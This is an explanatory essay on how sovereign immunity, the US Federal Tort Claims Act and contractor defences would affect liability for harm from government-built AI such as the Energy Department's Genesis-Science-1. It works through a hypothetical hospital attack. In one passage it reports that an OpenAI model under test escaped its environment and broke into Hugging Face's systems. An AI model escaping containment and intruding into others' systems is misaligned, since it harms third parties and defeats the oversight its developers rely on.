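# Sovereign immunity and liability for harms from government-built AI

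## Liability as a safety tool, and why state developers are a problem for it

Sovereign immunity is the rule that nobody can sue a state without its consent, in its own courts or another state's. Over the past century many governments have consented by law to certain kinds of lawsuit. Lawyers call this consent a waiver.

Sovereign immunity matters for AI because governments now develop AI systems as well as buying and regulating them, and because a leading proposal for keeping AI developers careful depends on lawsuits. Under that proposal, developers pay for injuries their systems cause, which gives them a reason to test more and release later. It is much less clear that this works when the developer is a state or works for one.

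Government-built AI is AI developed by a state body, or by a contractor, state-owned firm or public university on a state's behalf or with its resources. An agency may run the project itself, as with the US Department of Energy's Genesis-Science-1 model, or hire a company, as the US Defense Department did in 2025 when it gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million to build prototypes. State-owned enterprises, which are companies with their own legal personality that a state owns or controls, also build models, such as China Telecom's TeleChat series. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, the government research institute behind the Falcon models, is similar to these companies. Public universities build models too, including Apertus, a Swiss model that ETH Zurich and EPFL released in 2025. Proposals to nationalize AI companies, wholly or in part, could increase the number of state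 developers. Tech Policy Press' *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* argues that any public stake should leave a company's liability intact.

The first lawsuits over general-purpose AI models are against private companies such as OpenAI and Character Technologies. As of December 2026, no court ruling is known on harm from a government-built frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose systems). Any account of how the law would treat such a case is therefore based on precedent from other cases.

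### Torts, damages and fault

A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can sue for compensation. The US Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) gives the example of a surgeon who amputates a patient's right leg instead of the left. If the patient sues and wins, the court orders the surgeon to pay damages, which are money meant to compensate for the loss. Courts can add money for pain and suffering and, where the defendant behaved outrageously, punitive damages.

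Most claims rest on negligence, which is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. The person suing normally has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury of a kind the law recognises. To prove causation, they must show that the injury would not have happened without the breach, and that the link between them is direct enough that the defendant could reasonably have anticipated the result. Employers are generally liable for torts that their employees commit at work, which matters here because a state acts only through people.

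No-fault liability, also called strict liability, makes people liable for harm their activities cause even if they took every reasonable precaution. In *Your AI Breaks It?* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the examples of a person blasting with dynamite and the owner of a pet tiger. US courts reserve strict liability for a short list of activities they consider abnormally dangerous and for some claims over defective products.

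### Why paying should produce care

The case for liability as a safety tool comes from economics. A developer collects the gains from releasing a model early, while strangers bear much of the risk. Economists call this a negative externality, and *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) applies the textbook remedy of making whoever causes the harm pay for it.

Steven Shavell (2000), in *Economic Analysis of Law*, gives the example of a $500 precaution that would reduce the harm for which a party is liable from $3,000 to $2,000. The party takes the precaution because it saves $1,000 in liability. A party that will never have to pay for the harm has no financial reason to take it.

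*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2008) sets out the general form. Let x be spending on care, p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, and h the harm if one happens. The best level of spending for society, x*, minimizes x + p(x)h. Under no-fault liability, the injurer pays for both care and any harm, so its expected cost is also x + p(x)h and it chooses x*. Under negligence, suppose courts set the required care at x*. Spending more is a waste, because x* already frees the injurer from paying for harm. Spending less makes its expected cost x + p(x)h, which is more than x*, so it again chooses x*.

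The rules differ in how much risky activity they lead to. Under negligence, a careful injurer pays nothing for the accidents that care fails to prevent, and so does too much of the activity. Shavell gives research and development, which is most of what an AI laboratory does, as an example of conduct that may be hard to include in a standard of care.

The derivation assumes that whoever chooses x also pays h. Shavell discusses one case where this fails, the judgment-proof problem. An injurer whose assets are smaller than the harm has too little reason to be careful, since it cannot lose more than it owns. Rich states seldom have this problem, because they can tax or borrow to meet almost any award. They violate the assumption in a different way, because the person who decides how much testing to do does not pay the damages, which come from the treasury and ultimately from taxpayers.

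Compensating victims and deterring accidents are separate aims, and a rule can serve one without the other. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar that reaches a victim. Ordinary insurance is much cheaper, so he concludes that lawsuits must be justified largely by the accidents they prevent. If he is right, and if damages do not change how a state behaves, a compensation fund that pays people with defined injuries, without a lawsuit or proof of fault, could do the same job as a lawsuit against the state, at lower cost. Weil also relies on the distinction between compensation and deterrence when he rejects the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 as a model for AI. The act caps what nuclear plant operators owe and makes them insure up to the cap, which he thinks makes sense only if the main purpose of liability is to compensate.

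Many lawyers do not accept the economists' ranking. They hold that justice requires a wrongdoer to give the victim redress, whatever the effect on accident rates. On their view, a state that carelessly injures people should pay even if paying does not change its conduct.

### What tort law can do about frontier AI

In July 2026 an OpenAI model under test escaped its environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible. Porcaro (2026) wrote in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that the incident had left open the basic question of who should pay, and proposed no-fault liability.

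Weil wants the same rule, with an addition for the largest harms. Nobody can collect damages for a catastrophe that bankrupts the developer, so he would have courts award punitive damages for the risk of one when a smaller accident reveals it. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial tricks people into taking part, and 100 of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. If the jury finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, and each plaintiff gets $20 million in punitive damages on top of compensation. Weil concedes that current doctrine is an obstacle because it requires malice or recklessness for punitive damages.

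Ketan Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a qualified defence of negligence liability. Negligence applies to nearly everything a developer does, including internal use, weak security against theft and the free release of a model, where product liability may not apply because nobody has sold anything. Ramakrishnan also thinks it works better than no-fault liability when the stakes exceed the developer's assets. For example, a developer worth less than $1 trillion might choose between a release with a 1 percent risk of $1 trillion in damage and a more profitable one with a 1 percent risk of $5 trillion. Under no-fault liability, it loses everything in either disaster, so it chooses the more profitable release. Under negligence, it has some reason to choose the safer release, which improves its chance of persuading a jury that it took reasonable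 care.

Ramakrishnan is nonetheless pessimistic about tort law as the main safeguard. A developer that searches for dangers in its own model creates evidence for people who may later sue it, so the threat of lawsuits discourages testing and disclosure by the companies society most relies on to learn about the risks. And no liability rule gives a developer enough incentive to prevent harms larger than it can pay for. He concludes that independent parties need legal power to check developers' work before harm occurs. In September 2024 he wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that command-and-control regulation of AI might be premature, but he now says that dangerous capabilities are emerging.

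Ramakrishnan's argument is about companies and applies only partly to states. A laboratory that nobody can sue has no reason to avoid testing for fear of litigation, so immunity removes that perverse incentive along with the useful one. His remedy also loses force. Weil observes that nationalizing AI would undercut most administrative regulation as well as liability, presumably because the government would be supervising itself.

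### When the developer is a state

People use "immune" loosely for three different obstacles. A state may be immune from suit, in which case the court dismisses the claim without examining what happened. The court may instead hear the claim and rule for the state, because the law puts no duty on it or exempts the type of decision that led to the harm. Or the state may lose and not pay, because other rules prevent the winner from seizing its property. The victim goes uncompensated in all three cases, but each requires a different legal change. A waiver removes immunity from suit, but it does not create a missing duty, which requires a change in substantive tort law, and it may not help the victim collect a judgment if the state keeps its assets out of reach.

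In *The limits of liability*, a post otherwise optimistic about liability, Weil (2024) argues that the law will shield many governments from liability by default and that many new bills will continue to exempt them. Even where a government waives its immunity, he argues, the prospect of paying is unlikely to sway officials, who respond more to political than to economic incentives. He infers that liability would be a weak tool if governments took over the major AI laboratories, and a weak check on officials' use of AI even without such a takeover.

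The claim about default immunity is legal, and whether it is true depends on the country and the type of harm. In the United States, for instance, the Federal Tort Claims Act sets out whether, when and how people can sue the federal government for its employees' torts. The claim about officials is empirical, and Weil offers no evidence for it. It is plausible because officials choose the level of care while the treasury pays the damages. But a lawsuit can still hurt officials politically. Ramakrishnan cites research finding that, for companies, the reputational damage from litigation deters more than the money does, and negligence suits in particular bring internal decisions to light. An official who doesn't mind the treasury paying damages may still fear testifying about a skipped test. Evidence about actual governments is needed to show how often that happens.

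As an alternative, Weil suggests law-following AI, meaning AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) designed to obey the law. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives further reasons why lawsuits and prosecutions constrain governments less than private actors, including pardons and indemnification, in which the state pays an official's damages. Few workshop participants disputed that liability will deter a government's AI agents less than its human staff, though a workshop on this proposal is a sympathetic audience. Law-following AI is also aimed mainly at governments that use AI agents to break the law, and it offers much less protection when a government publishes a model and a stranger misuses it.

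### The hospital example

Suppose a public body trains a model, skips one of its planned safety tests and releases the weights, the trained parameters that make the model work. Anyone can download and run this open-weight model, so the body cannot undo the release. Criminals then use the model to shut down a hospital network. Three patients die, and repairs cost 40 million dollars.

The families and the hospital would have a serious negligence claim against a private company in the United States, though it would have some weak points. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) consider a similar case in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, in which a company releases a system without carefully evaluating its potential for misuse and a criminal uses it to write a destructive computer worm. They think the company is plausibly liable. A criminal's intervention tends to free the developer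 only if it was unforeseeable, and AI companies warn of such misuse. Still, courts have sometimes protected gun makers from liability for foreseeable misuse, and states could divide over AI in the same way. The repair bill may also be harder to recover than damages for the deaths if a court treats part of it as purely financial loss.

Proving causation is the larger obstacle. The plaintiffs must show that the attackers used this model, but the developer has no usage logs for a downloaded copy. Ramakrishnan points out the perverse result that the riskier form of release also makes it harder to trace harm to the developer. The plaintiffs must also show that the skipped test would have revealed the danger and led the body to hold the model back or add safeguards that worked. Courts sometimes relax this burden. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a suit against the federal government over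 a drug overdose at a naval hospital, a federal appeals court held that when an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that accident happens, a court may infer the causal link.

Replacing the company with a public body changes the case at several points, and four questions locate them under any legal regime.

1. Can the victims sue the body at all, and in which country's courts?
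2. What must they prove? A regime may require carelessness or only harm, and it may exempt the decision to skip a test as a matter of policy.
3. Who pays: the body from its own budget, the national treasury, a contractor, an insurer, or nobody?
4. Does paying change conduct, so that the next public body with a deadline and an unfinished list of tests runs the last one?

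## The US Department of Energy's model and the Federal Tort Claims Act

In July 2026 the US Department of Energy and Arcee AI, a San Francisco company, announced Genesis-Science-1, an open-weight model for scientific research. It closely resembles the hypothetical model in the hospital example. Anyone seeking damages from the department after a similar accident would have to bring a claim under the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, through which Congress consents to most tort suits against the federal government. Their chances would depend mainly on who made the careless decision and whether a binding rule had left that person any choice.

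### Who builds Genesis-Science-1

The model belongs to the Genesis Mission, a program that a November 2025 executive order created to speed up American science with AI. *Genesis-Science-1* (Arcee AI, 2026) describes a language model with roughly a trillion parameters, combined with software that lets it carry out long research tasks such as repairing old scientific code. Arcee's largest earlier model has 400 billion parameters. Dina (2026) reports in *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation* that the company spent about $20 million on its entire 2025 range of models.

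Arcee does most of the building. According to Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026), the company finds the computing power, prepares the training data, and trains, evaluates and releases the model. The department's scientists and national laboratories supply data, define the tasks the model should learn, design evaluations and judge the results. Universities and companies can also offer data. The department reviews their offers for scientific fit, rights and handling, readiness of experts and evaluations, and technical integration before making a final selection (U.S. Department of Energy, 2026). Material from the department's laboratories must pass its release review before Arcee can train on it.

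The partners promise that the model will use approved tools inside a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and that the system will log its prompts, code changes and conclusions. They also promise that people will approve decisions about safety, security, publication and the use of resources, and that the model will not get open-ended access to the department's computers. These controls apply to the model as the laboratories run it, but someone who downloads the weights can run them with no sandbox, log or human approver. The U.S. Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1* leaves the design and enforcement of controls to whichever institution uses the model. The announcements describe evaluations of scientific quality but no misuse test that the model must pass before release.

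In July Arcee promised to release the weights "later this year". On August 7 the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) named Genesis-Science-1 as the first of a planned family of open models, and a month later its website still described the model in the future tense. As of early December 2026, there is no sign of a release.

### What the Act allows

Until 1946, a person injured by a federal employee could do little except ask Congress for a private bill, a law that grants money to a named person. The Congress of 1939 and 1940 considered more than 1,700 of these bills and passed more than 300, according to *The Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA)*, an overview written for Congress (Contino and Kuersten, 2023). Critics thought the system was slow and open to favoritism, and it took up a lot of legislators' time.

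The Act moved such disputes to the federal courts but created no new torts. The United States is liable for the negligent or wrongful acts of its employees at work if a private person would be liable in the same circumstances, under the law of the place where the act or omission happened. In the hospital example, that place is the state where staff skipped the test, even if the hospital is in another state. In *Richards v. United States* (1962), the Supreme Court held that courts must also follow that state's rules for choosing between the laws of different states. The comparison with a private person is easy here because companies publish open-weight models too.

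The Act's definition of "employee" is a bigger obstacle. It covers members of the armed forces and people acting officially for a federal agency, even unpaid, but excludes independent contractors. Courts decide whether someone is a contractor mainly by looking at whether the government controls the details of the work. If an Arcee engineer skips the test, the families have no claim against the government for the mistake and would have to sue Arcee. Showing that a national laboratory was at fault would not be enough either, because contractors run 16 of the department's 17 national laboratories, including Argonne, which hosts the contribution website for Genesis-Science-1. So the families need to show that a federal official made a careless decision, such as a program manager waiving a test or approving the release.

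Claimants must also file a claim with the agency for a specific sum within two years of the harm, and that sum normally limits what they can later ask for in court. The agency has six months to pay, refuse or negotiate. If it refuses or does not answer, they can sue in federal court, where a judge decides the case without a jury. Contino and Kuersten trace the absence of a jury to a worry in Congress that jurors would see the government mainly as a defendant with unlimited money.

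The Act also bars punitive damages, which rules out Weil's proposal for catastrophic risks. If a federal agency had developed the drug trial system in his example, the victims would collect only compensation, with nothing added for the catastrophe the agency risked.

The Act also rules out no-fault liability. In *Laird v. Nelms*, military aircraft on a training flight damaged a house in North Carolina with a sonic boom. The owners could not show that the flight was negligently planned or flown, but an appeals court let them proceed on the theory that it was an ultrahazardous activity. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed in 1972 because Congress had consented only to suits over a "negligent or wrongful act or omission". If a state adopted the no-fault rule for advanced AI that Weil and Porcaro want, the rule would bind private laboratories, but federal ones would still be judged under a negligence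 standard unless Congress amended the Act.

Federal employees are immune from almost any tort suit over their work. Since 1988, the government has replaced them as the defendant, and it cannot recover the money from them if it loses. They keep this protection even when an exception in the Act defeats the claim against the government, which leaves some victims with nobody to sue. A standing fund at the Treasury pays the judgments. In the 2022 fiscal year, the government paid about $525 million under the Act, and people filed 3,030 tort suits against it.

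### Combat, foreign injuries and false statements

Congress kept immunity for more than a dozen kinds of claim. Three of these exceptions matter for AI whether or not a policy decision is involved.

The government is immune from claims arising from the combatant activities of the armed forces in time of war. This immunity would cover many injuries from a military model used in battle. It would not protect the department in the hospital example, where the attackers are criminals and the developer is a civilian agency.

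The Act also bars claims "arising in a foreign country." In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), a Mexican doctor sued over his abduction in Mexico, which US drug agents had planned in California. The Supreme Court held that the Act bars claims for injuries suffered abroad, even if the careless or wrongful planning took place in the United States. This exception leaves a large gap for open-weight models, because people anywhere can download them. If the attackers shut down a hospital in Toronto, its patients would have no claim under the Act, though patients in Buffalo could sue over the same release.

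The exception for misrepresentation covers careless false statements as well as lies. In *United States v. Neustadt* (1961), the buyers of a house relied on a federal appraisal that missed serious defects, and the Supreme Court held that the exception barred their claim. By the same reasoning, a company that installed Genesis-Science-1 because the department had wrongly described it as safe would probably lose. The hospital's patients are in a better position because they never read the department's description of the model and their complaint is about its release.

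### The discretionary function exception

The most important exception bars any claim based on an employee's "discretionary function or duty", "whether or not the discretion involved be abused". It is meant to stop judges from using tort suits to second-guess policy. Contino and Kuersten report that the government has used it to defeat claims over radiation, asbestos, Agent Orange and HIV. The Supreme Court interpreted the exception in four main cases, the first of which arose from an explosion that has a good deal in common with the hospital example.

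After the Second World War, the US government had ammonium nitrate fertilizer made to its own specifications for export to countries under military occupation. According to HeinOnline's *The Explosion That Destroyed Texas City* (2025), the fertilizer had a coating that made it more likely to catch fire by itself and was packed in paper sacks with no warning on them. On April 16, 1947, a fire aboard a ship in Texas City, Texas, set off a cargo of the fertilizer, and a second ship exploded the next day. More than 500 people died. A test case for some 300 claims totaling $200 million reached the U.S. Supreme Court in *Dalehite v. United States* (1953). The trial judge had found the government negligent in adopting the export program, making the fertilizer and supervising its loading.

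The Supreme Court ruled for the government by four votes to three. Nobody disputed that the decision to start the program was discretionary. Justice Reed's opinion extended the exception to decisions that put the program into effect, including how to coat, bag and label the fertilizer. Reed also applied it to testing, reasoning that officials had shipped the fertilizer for more than three years without an accident, so it was for them to decide whether it needed more experiments. The testing holding is the closest the Court has come to ruling on a government developer that tests too little before release. Justice Jackson wrote in dissent that the majority had merely amended the old rule that "The King can do no wrong" to read "The King can do only little wrongs."

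The victims went back to Congress for compensation, the route that the Act was meant to replace. In 1955 Congress passed a relief act for Texas City, and the government eventually made nearly 1,400 awards totaling about $17 million, less than a tenth of the sum at stake in the lawsuit.

*United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984) applied the discretionary function exception to a safety regulator. A fire in the lavatory of a Boeing 707 filled the cabin with smoke and killed most of the people on board. The airline and the victims' families sued, arguing that federal inspectors had certified the aircraft in 1958 even though its waste bins violated fire safety rules. The inspectors had never checked the bins, because the agency relied on manufacturers to follow the rules and checked only a sample of their work. The Court held that the exception barred the claim because deciding how closely to check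 is a choice about how to use limited staff and money. If the Department of Energy let Arcee run its own safety evaluations and reviewed only a few, a suit over that supervision would probably fail for the same reason.

Plaintiffs finally won at the U.S. Supreme Court in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988). In May 1979 Kevan Berkovitz, then two months old, took a dose of the oral polio vaccine Orimune. Within a month he caught polio, which left him almost completely paralyzed and unable to breathe without a respirator. His family claimed that one federal agency had licensed the vaccine without first receiving test data its rules required, and that another had approved his batch for release although it failed the safety standards. The lower court had dismissed the case, comparing the agencies to the inspectors in *Varig*.

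The Supreme Court reversed unanimously. An employee has no discretion when a federal statute, regulation or policy specifically prescribes what to do, because the employee can only obey or disobey. The exception therefore does not cover issuing a license without the required data. The family also said the agency had adopted a policy of testing every batch and blocking any that failed. If so, that claim could go ahead, even though the agency had made the policy itself and could have chosen a looser one.

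*United States v. Gaubert* (1991) held that the exception can cover everyday operations as well as high-level planning. Lower courts had often read *Dalehite* as protecting only planning. Thomas Gaubert was the chairman and largest shareholder of a Texas savings bank. Federal regulators persuaded him to give up control, then became involved in running the bank, including hiring consultants and settling salary disputes. The bank became insolvent, and he sued for $100 million. Under *Gaubert*, everyday decisions qualify for the exception if they involve choices that policy could inform. When a regulation gives an employee discretion, courts presume that the employee used it for policy reasons. The exception does not cover an official who drives carelessly on government business and hits another car, an example the Court gave.

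*Berkovitz* and *Gaubert* together give courts a two-step test. The court first asks whether the employee had a choice. The employee had none if a specific and mandatory federal rule dictated the action. If there was a choice, the court asks whether it was the kind that could rest on social, economic or political policy. The discretionary function exception bars the claim only if both answers are yes.

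### What Martin left open

The most recent ruling, *Martin v. United States* (2025), concerns an October 2017 FBI raid on the Atlanta home of Curtrina Martin, her partner and her seven-year-old son. The lead agent's GPS device had taken him to the wrong address. The family sued under the Act, which since 1974 has allowed claims for certain deliberate torts by law enforcement officers, such as assault and false arrest, that it bars for other employees. As the Congressional Research Service's *Martin v. United States* (2025) explains, the Supreme Court held that this allowance does not override the discretionary function exception. The Court also rejected a separate defence that the Eleventh Circuit, the regional appeals court, had created, and sent the case back without deciding whether the exception covers a raid on the wrong house.

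The Court also declined to settle whether the employee must actually have weighed any policy, a disagreement that matters more for AI. According to the *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on the case, *Martin v. United States*, nine appeals courts require only that policy could in theory have informed the act. Only the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, requires a real connection to policy. In most of the country, if an employee simply forgot to run a test, a government lawyer could defend the omission by pointing out that an official might reasonably have skipped the test to save time or money. The comment argues that this contradicts the Act, since conduct cannot be "based upon" a judgment that nobody made.

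Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, wrote separately that some choices by officials do not involve the kind of policy judgment Congress meant to protect, and she doubted that the raid involved such judgment. Her reading would help the hospital's patients, but only two justices endorsed it. The Act lets people sue where they live, so a family in Philadelphia could already rely on the Third Circuit's rule.

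### The hospital example, decision by decision

If federal employees make all the decisions about the model in the hospital example, the contractor problem does not arise. The Department makes at least five decisions leading up to the accident, and the exception does not apply to all of them in the same way.

The government is immune from suit over its decision to build the model. To hold that the Department of Energy should never have trained an open scientific model, a judge would have to overrule the Genesis Mission. Similarly, the Texas City victims could not challenge the decision to export fertilizer.

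The choice of training data is also mostly protected, because officials have to weigh scientific value against security and cost. But the department requires its own material to pass a release review. Suppose an employee sends Arcee files on weaknesses in hospital power systems without submitting them for review, and the model learns to exploit those weaknesses. If the review rules leave no room for exceptions, skipping the review resembles the polio vaccine case, in which an agency issued a license without the required data. The families would still have to prove that those files made the attack possible, which would be hard because the model learned from an enormous amount of text.

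The test plan sets the number of safety tests, the dangers they cover, and the time and money spent on them. *Varig* protected tradeoffs of this kind, and *Dalehite* protected a decision not to experiment further. A plaintiff whose only argument is that the plan was poor will lose, even if every outside expert agrees.

The families' best claim is that a required test was skipped, so much depends on whether the test was required. The body in the hospital example skipped a test that it had planned. If the plan was a working document that the project manager could change, skipping the test to meet a deadline was the sort of tradeoff that the exception covers. If agency policy required every model to pass the test before release and allowed no waivers, the manager had no choice and the case goes forward. If the policy allowed waivers, a manager who used the power to waive the test would be protected,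 but a manager who lacked that power and left the test out would not.

Deciding whether to release the weights involves balancing the benefits of open science against the danger of misuse, and few judges would second-guess that decision. But if a rule makes release conditional on a test result, releasing the weights without that result breaks the rule and is open to challenge. If a technician meant to publish the approved version but uploaded an earlier one without its safeguards, the mistake would resemble that of the official who drives into another car. The government might reply that it had discretion over its release procedures, and under the majority reading of the exception that could be enough to preserve its immunity.

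Getting past the exception would only let the families' suit proceed. Breaking a federal testing rule is good evidence of carelessness, but the families would still have to prove causation, which would be as hard as in a suit against a company.

### Do binding rules discourage agencies from making rules?

*Berkovitz* gives agencies a reason to avoid strict safety rules. An agency that tells its staff they "must" run a test can be sued when they don't, but it usually can't be sued if it said only that they "should consider" the test. On this argument, a cautious agency lawyer would prefer guidance to rules, and the threat of liability would weaken the safety practices it was meant to strengthen. Congress had a similar worry when it created the discretionary function exception, which was meant to keep fear of lawsuits from leading officials to make worse policy. The two-step test removes that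 fear from decisions made under loose guidance, but not from the decision to write a strict rule.

The legal premise is right, but there are reasons to doubt that it has much effect on agencies. A binding rule costs an agency nothing in damages as long as its staff follow it, so the incentive to avoid such rules is strongest for agencies that expect to break them and weak for one that intends to run the test anyway. Agencies also seldom pay, because most judgments come out of the Treasury's fund. And they have other reasons to write firm rules, since Congress may order them to and managers want subordinates to do as they are told. The doctrine shows that agencies have a motive, but confirming that they act on it would take a comparison of their internal rules before and after 1988, or testimony from the lawyers who draft them.

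Even if an agency sets no rule of its own, Congress, the president or the White House budget office could require a specific test before any federal body publishes a model's weights. The exception would then not bar suits over a skipped test, and the Act would not need to change.

Current federal AI policy does not go that far. The broadest document is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before they use it and to assess its likely effects. An agency that ran no test might break a duty specific enough to satisfy *Berkovitz*. But the memorandum lets agencies decide what the test should be, and senior officials can waive the requirement. It also concerns AI that agencies use for decisions affecting people's rights or safety, rather than models they publish for others to run. The AI Risk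 Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2023, is voluntary.

Neither document would remove a federal official's discretion to skip the test in the hospital example. The department's review of data before release is more likely to do so, as is any mandatory test plan it adopts for Genesis-Science-1. Until it adopts such a plan, the department has more legal protection if it makes fewer commitments.

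### GPS and the lighthouse

The federal government already runs a powerful technology for public use, the Global Positioning System (GPS). Its satellite signals are free to anyone with a receiver, and pilots, ships, banks and telephone networks depend on them. GPS is an example of how the Act might separate the decision to offer a technology from carelessness in running it.

Until May 2000 the US military deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate so that enemies could not use it to aim weapons. A driver who got lost as a result could not have sued, because trading civilian accuracy for security is a clear example of a policy choice. No official weighed such a tradeoff in the accident of January 2016, when the Air Force took an old satellite out of service and a fault in its ground software sent out time signals that were wrong by about 13 microseconds. The error lasted for hours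 and disturbed telecommunications and broadcasting equipment in several countries.

The closest precedent is *Indian Towing Co. v. United States* (1955), in which a tug ran aground near the coast of Louisiana and seawater ruined the cargo on its barge. The owners blamed the Coast Guard for letting a lighthouse lamp go out and giving no warning. The Supreme Court held that the government did not have to provide a lighthouse, but that once it did and sailors came to rely on it, it had to take reasonable care to keep it working. In *Berkovitz*, the Court cited the case as an example of conduct outside the discretionary function exception, because failing to maintain the lamp involved no policy judgment. On this reasoning, a shipowner harmed by a faulty GPS signal would have an argument for liability, though the government would reply that decisions about satellite software involve tradeoffs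 between cost and reliability.

The comparison helps some possible AI plaintiffs more than others. If the department ran Genesis-Science-1 as an online service that hospitals used to plan treatment, a careless update that made the model give dangerous doses would be like the broken light. The patients in the hospital example, however, did not rely on the model. Their injury is more like that of someone attacked by a criminal whose drone uses GPS to find its target, and nobody would expect the government to pay for that merely because it provides the signal. These patients cannot win by challenging the decision to make the technology public, so their complaint has to be about the skipped test.

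The military can correct a GPS signal or switch it off, so a plaintiff can point to each hour in which it failed to act. The department could not correct or switch off a model after publishing its weights, so a plaintiff would have to show negligence before release, when officials make most of the choices that the discretionary function exception protects.

### The rise in claims in 2026

Claims under the Act have been in the news for reasons unrelated to AI. Perez (2026), in *Immigration advocates are turning to an obscure law*, reported on December 3 that people who say the Trump administration's immigration crackdown injured them are increasingly using it. The ACLU's *We've Filed More Than 50 Legal Claims Over Abuse* describes 54 claims that its affiliates announced on July 29 on behalf of people in 17 states and Washington, D.C. One is for a pregnant woman whom immigration officers held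 for nearly a month with her husband and four children in a cell with little access to running water. In another case, a man is demanding $20 million for what he says was a false arrest, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

The growth shows that people will use a neglected law when federal conduct injures many of them and they have few other ways to get compensation. It also shows how much help they need. Stanford Law School's *Holding Federal Officials Accountable* (2026) introduces a 75-page guide to the Act for lawyers in Minnesota by Nora Freeman Engstrom and Malka Herman, who consider the Act a powerful tool that lawyers seldom use. The National Immigration Project's *How to Sue the U.S. Government* (2026) warns that lawsuits under the Act often last several years, and the Martin family's case is in its ninth year.

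The number of new claims does not yet show whether the Act compensates people well or makes officials more careful, because most are still waiting for the agency to decide whether to pay. Many also differ legally from the hospital example, since they accuse officers of assault or false arrest and so depend on the special allowance for law enforcement. A family suing an AI laboratory would have only a negligence claim. It would also have far more trouble identifying the federal employee responsible, since a detainee usually knows which agency was holding them, while the attackers' copy of a model contains no record of who decided to skip a test.

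## Companies that build AI for the US government

The Federal Tort Claims Act does not cover contractors, so people harmed by a careless mistake at Arcee AI would have to sue the company. Many of them would be better off suing Arcee than the government because the Act's restrictions do not apply to the company. They can ask for a jury and punitive damages, and they can rely on no-fault liability in any state that adopts it for AI. Investors valued Arcee at a little over $1 billion in 2026, so it could probably pay for the harm in the hospital example, though not for a much larger disaster.

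The contractors that run the Department of Energy's national laboratories are in much the same position. A company set up by the University of Chicago runs Argonne, a Honeywell subsidiary runs Sandia, and the University of California runs Lawrence Berkeley. A state university may have immunity of its own as an arm of its state, but a private operator does not.

A contractor can avoid liability if the government told it to do what caused the harm. Four Supreme Court decisions, two of them from 2026, set the limits of that protection.

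### Following the government's instructions

In *Yearsley v. W.A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940), a construction company built dikes in the Missouri River under a federal contract to improve navigation. The dikes shifted the current, and the river carried away about 95 acres of the Yearsleys' land. The Supreme Court held that the company owed them nothing, because Congress had the power to order the work and the company had only carried it out. A contractor is liable if it goes beyond its authority, or if the government had no power to grant that authority. The Court added that if the erosion amounted to a taking of property, the owners could seek compensation from the government. The hospital's patients could not seek that compensation, because carelessness that leads to a death is not a taking.

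Contractors came to call this protection "derivative sovereign immunity", on the theory that they shared the government's own immunity. The Court rejected that idea in February 2026 in *GEO Group v. Menocal*. GEO runs an immigration detention center in Aurora, Colorado. Detainees sued over a policy that made them clean common areas without pay or face up to 72 hours in solitary confinement, and over another that paid them $1 a day for other work. GEO replied that the immigration agency had authorized both policies. The trial judge found no such instruction in the contract, and GEO tried to appeal before trial.

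Justice Kagan's opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, holds that *Yearsley* is a defence to liability and not an immunity from suit. A government with immunity need not show that it obeyed the law, but a contractor relying on *Yearsley* argues that it did, because the government lawfully authorized its conduct and it stayed within its instructions. The contractor therefore has to go through trial and can appeal only if it loses. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Holds That Denials Of Contractor “Immunity” Are Not Immediately Appealable* (2026) notes one exception, which is that the trial judge can certify a question for early appeal. Mann, in *Court rejects ICE contractor’s right to immediate appeal*, doubts that the decision changes much in practice, since the justices had never accepted the broader theory. Even so, an AI company that claims to have followed orders cannot count on ending the case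 before it has to hand over its testing records. If Ramakrishnan is right that this kind of exposure deters companies more than damages do, much of a lawsuit's value comes from this disclosure.

### Designs the government approved

The other main defence comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, survived a crash off Virginia in 1983 but drowned because he could not get out. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outward, against the water pressure, and a jury awarded $725,000. The manufacturer replied that the hatch matched the design the government had approved.

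By five votes to four, the Court held that federal law displaces state tort law in such a case if the contractor meets three conditions:

1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

The Court based its reasoning on the discretionary function exception. Choosing a military design means trading safety against combat effectiveness, and the Court did not want juries to second-guess that choice in suits against the manufacturer. It also expected contractors to raise their prices to cover the risk of liability, so the government would end up paying for a decision that Congress had protected. The Court added the warning condition because contractors would otherwise have had a reason to hide dangers they knew about.

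*Boyle* does not shield contractors from liability for every product the government buys. If an official orders stock helicopters by model number, the government has no particular interest in which way the hatch opens, and the manufacturer is liable as usual. The same is true of an air conditioner when the contract specifies its cooling capacity but not its design, because the manufacturer can include a safety feature required by state law and still fulfill the contract.

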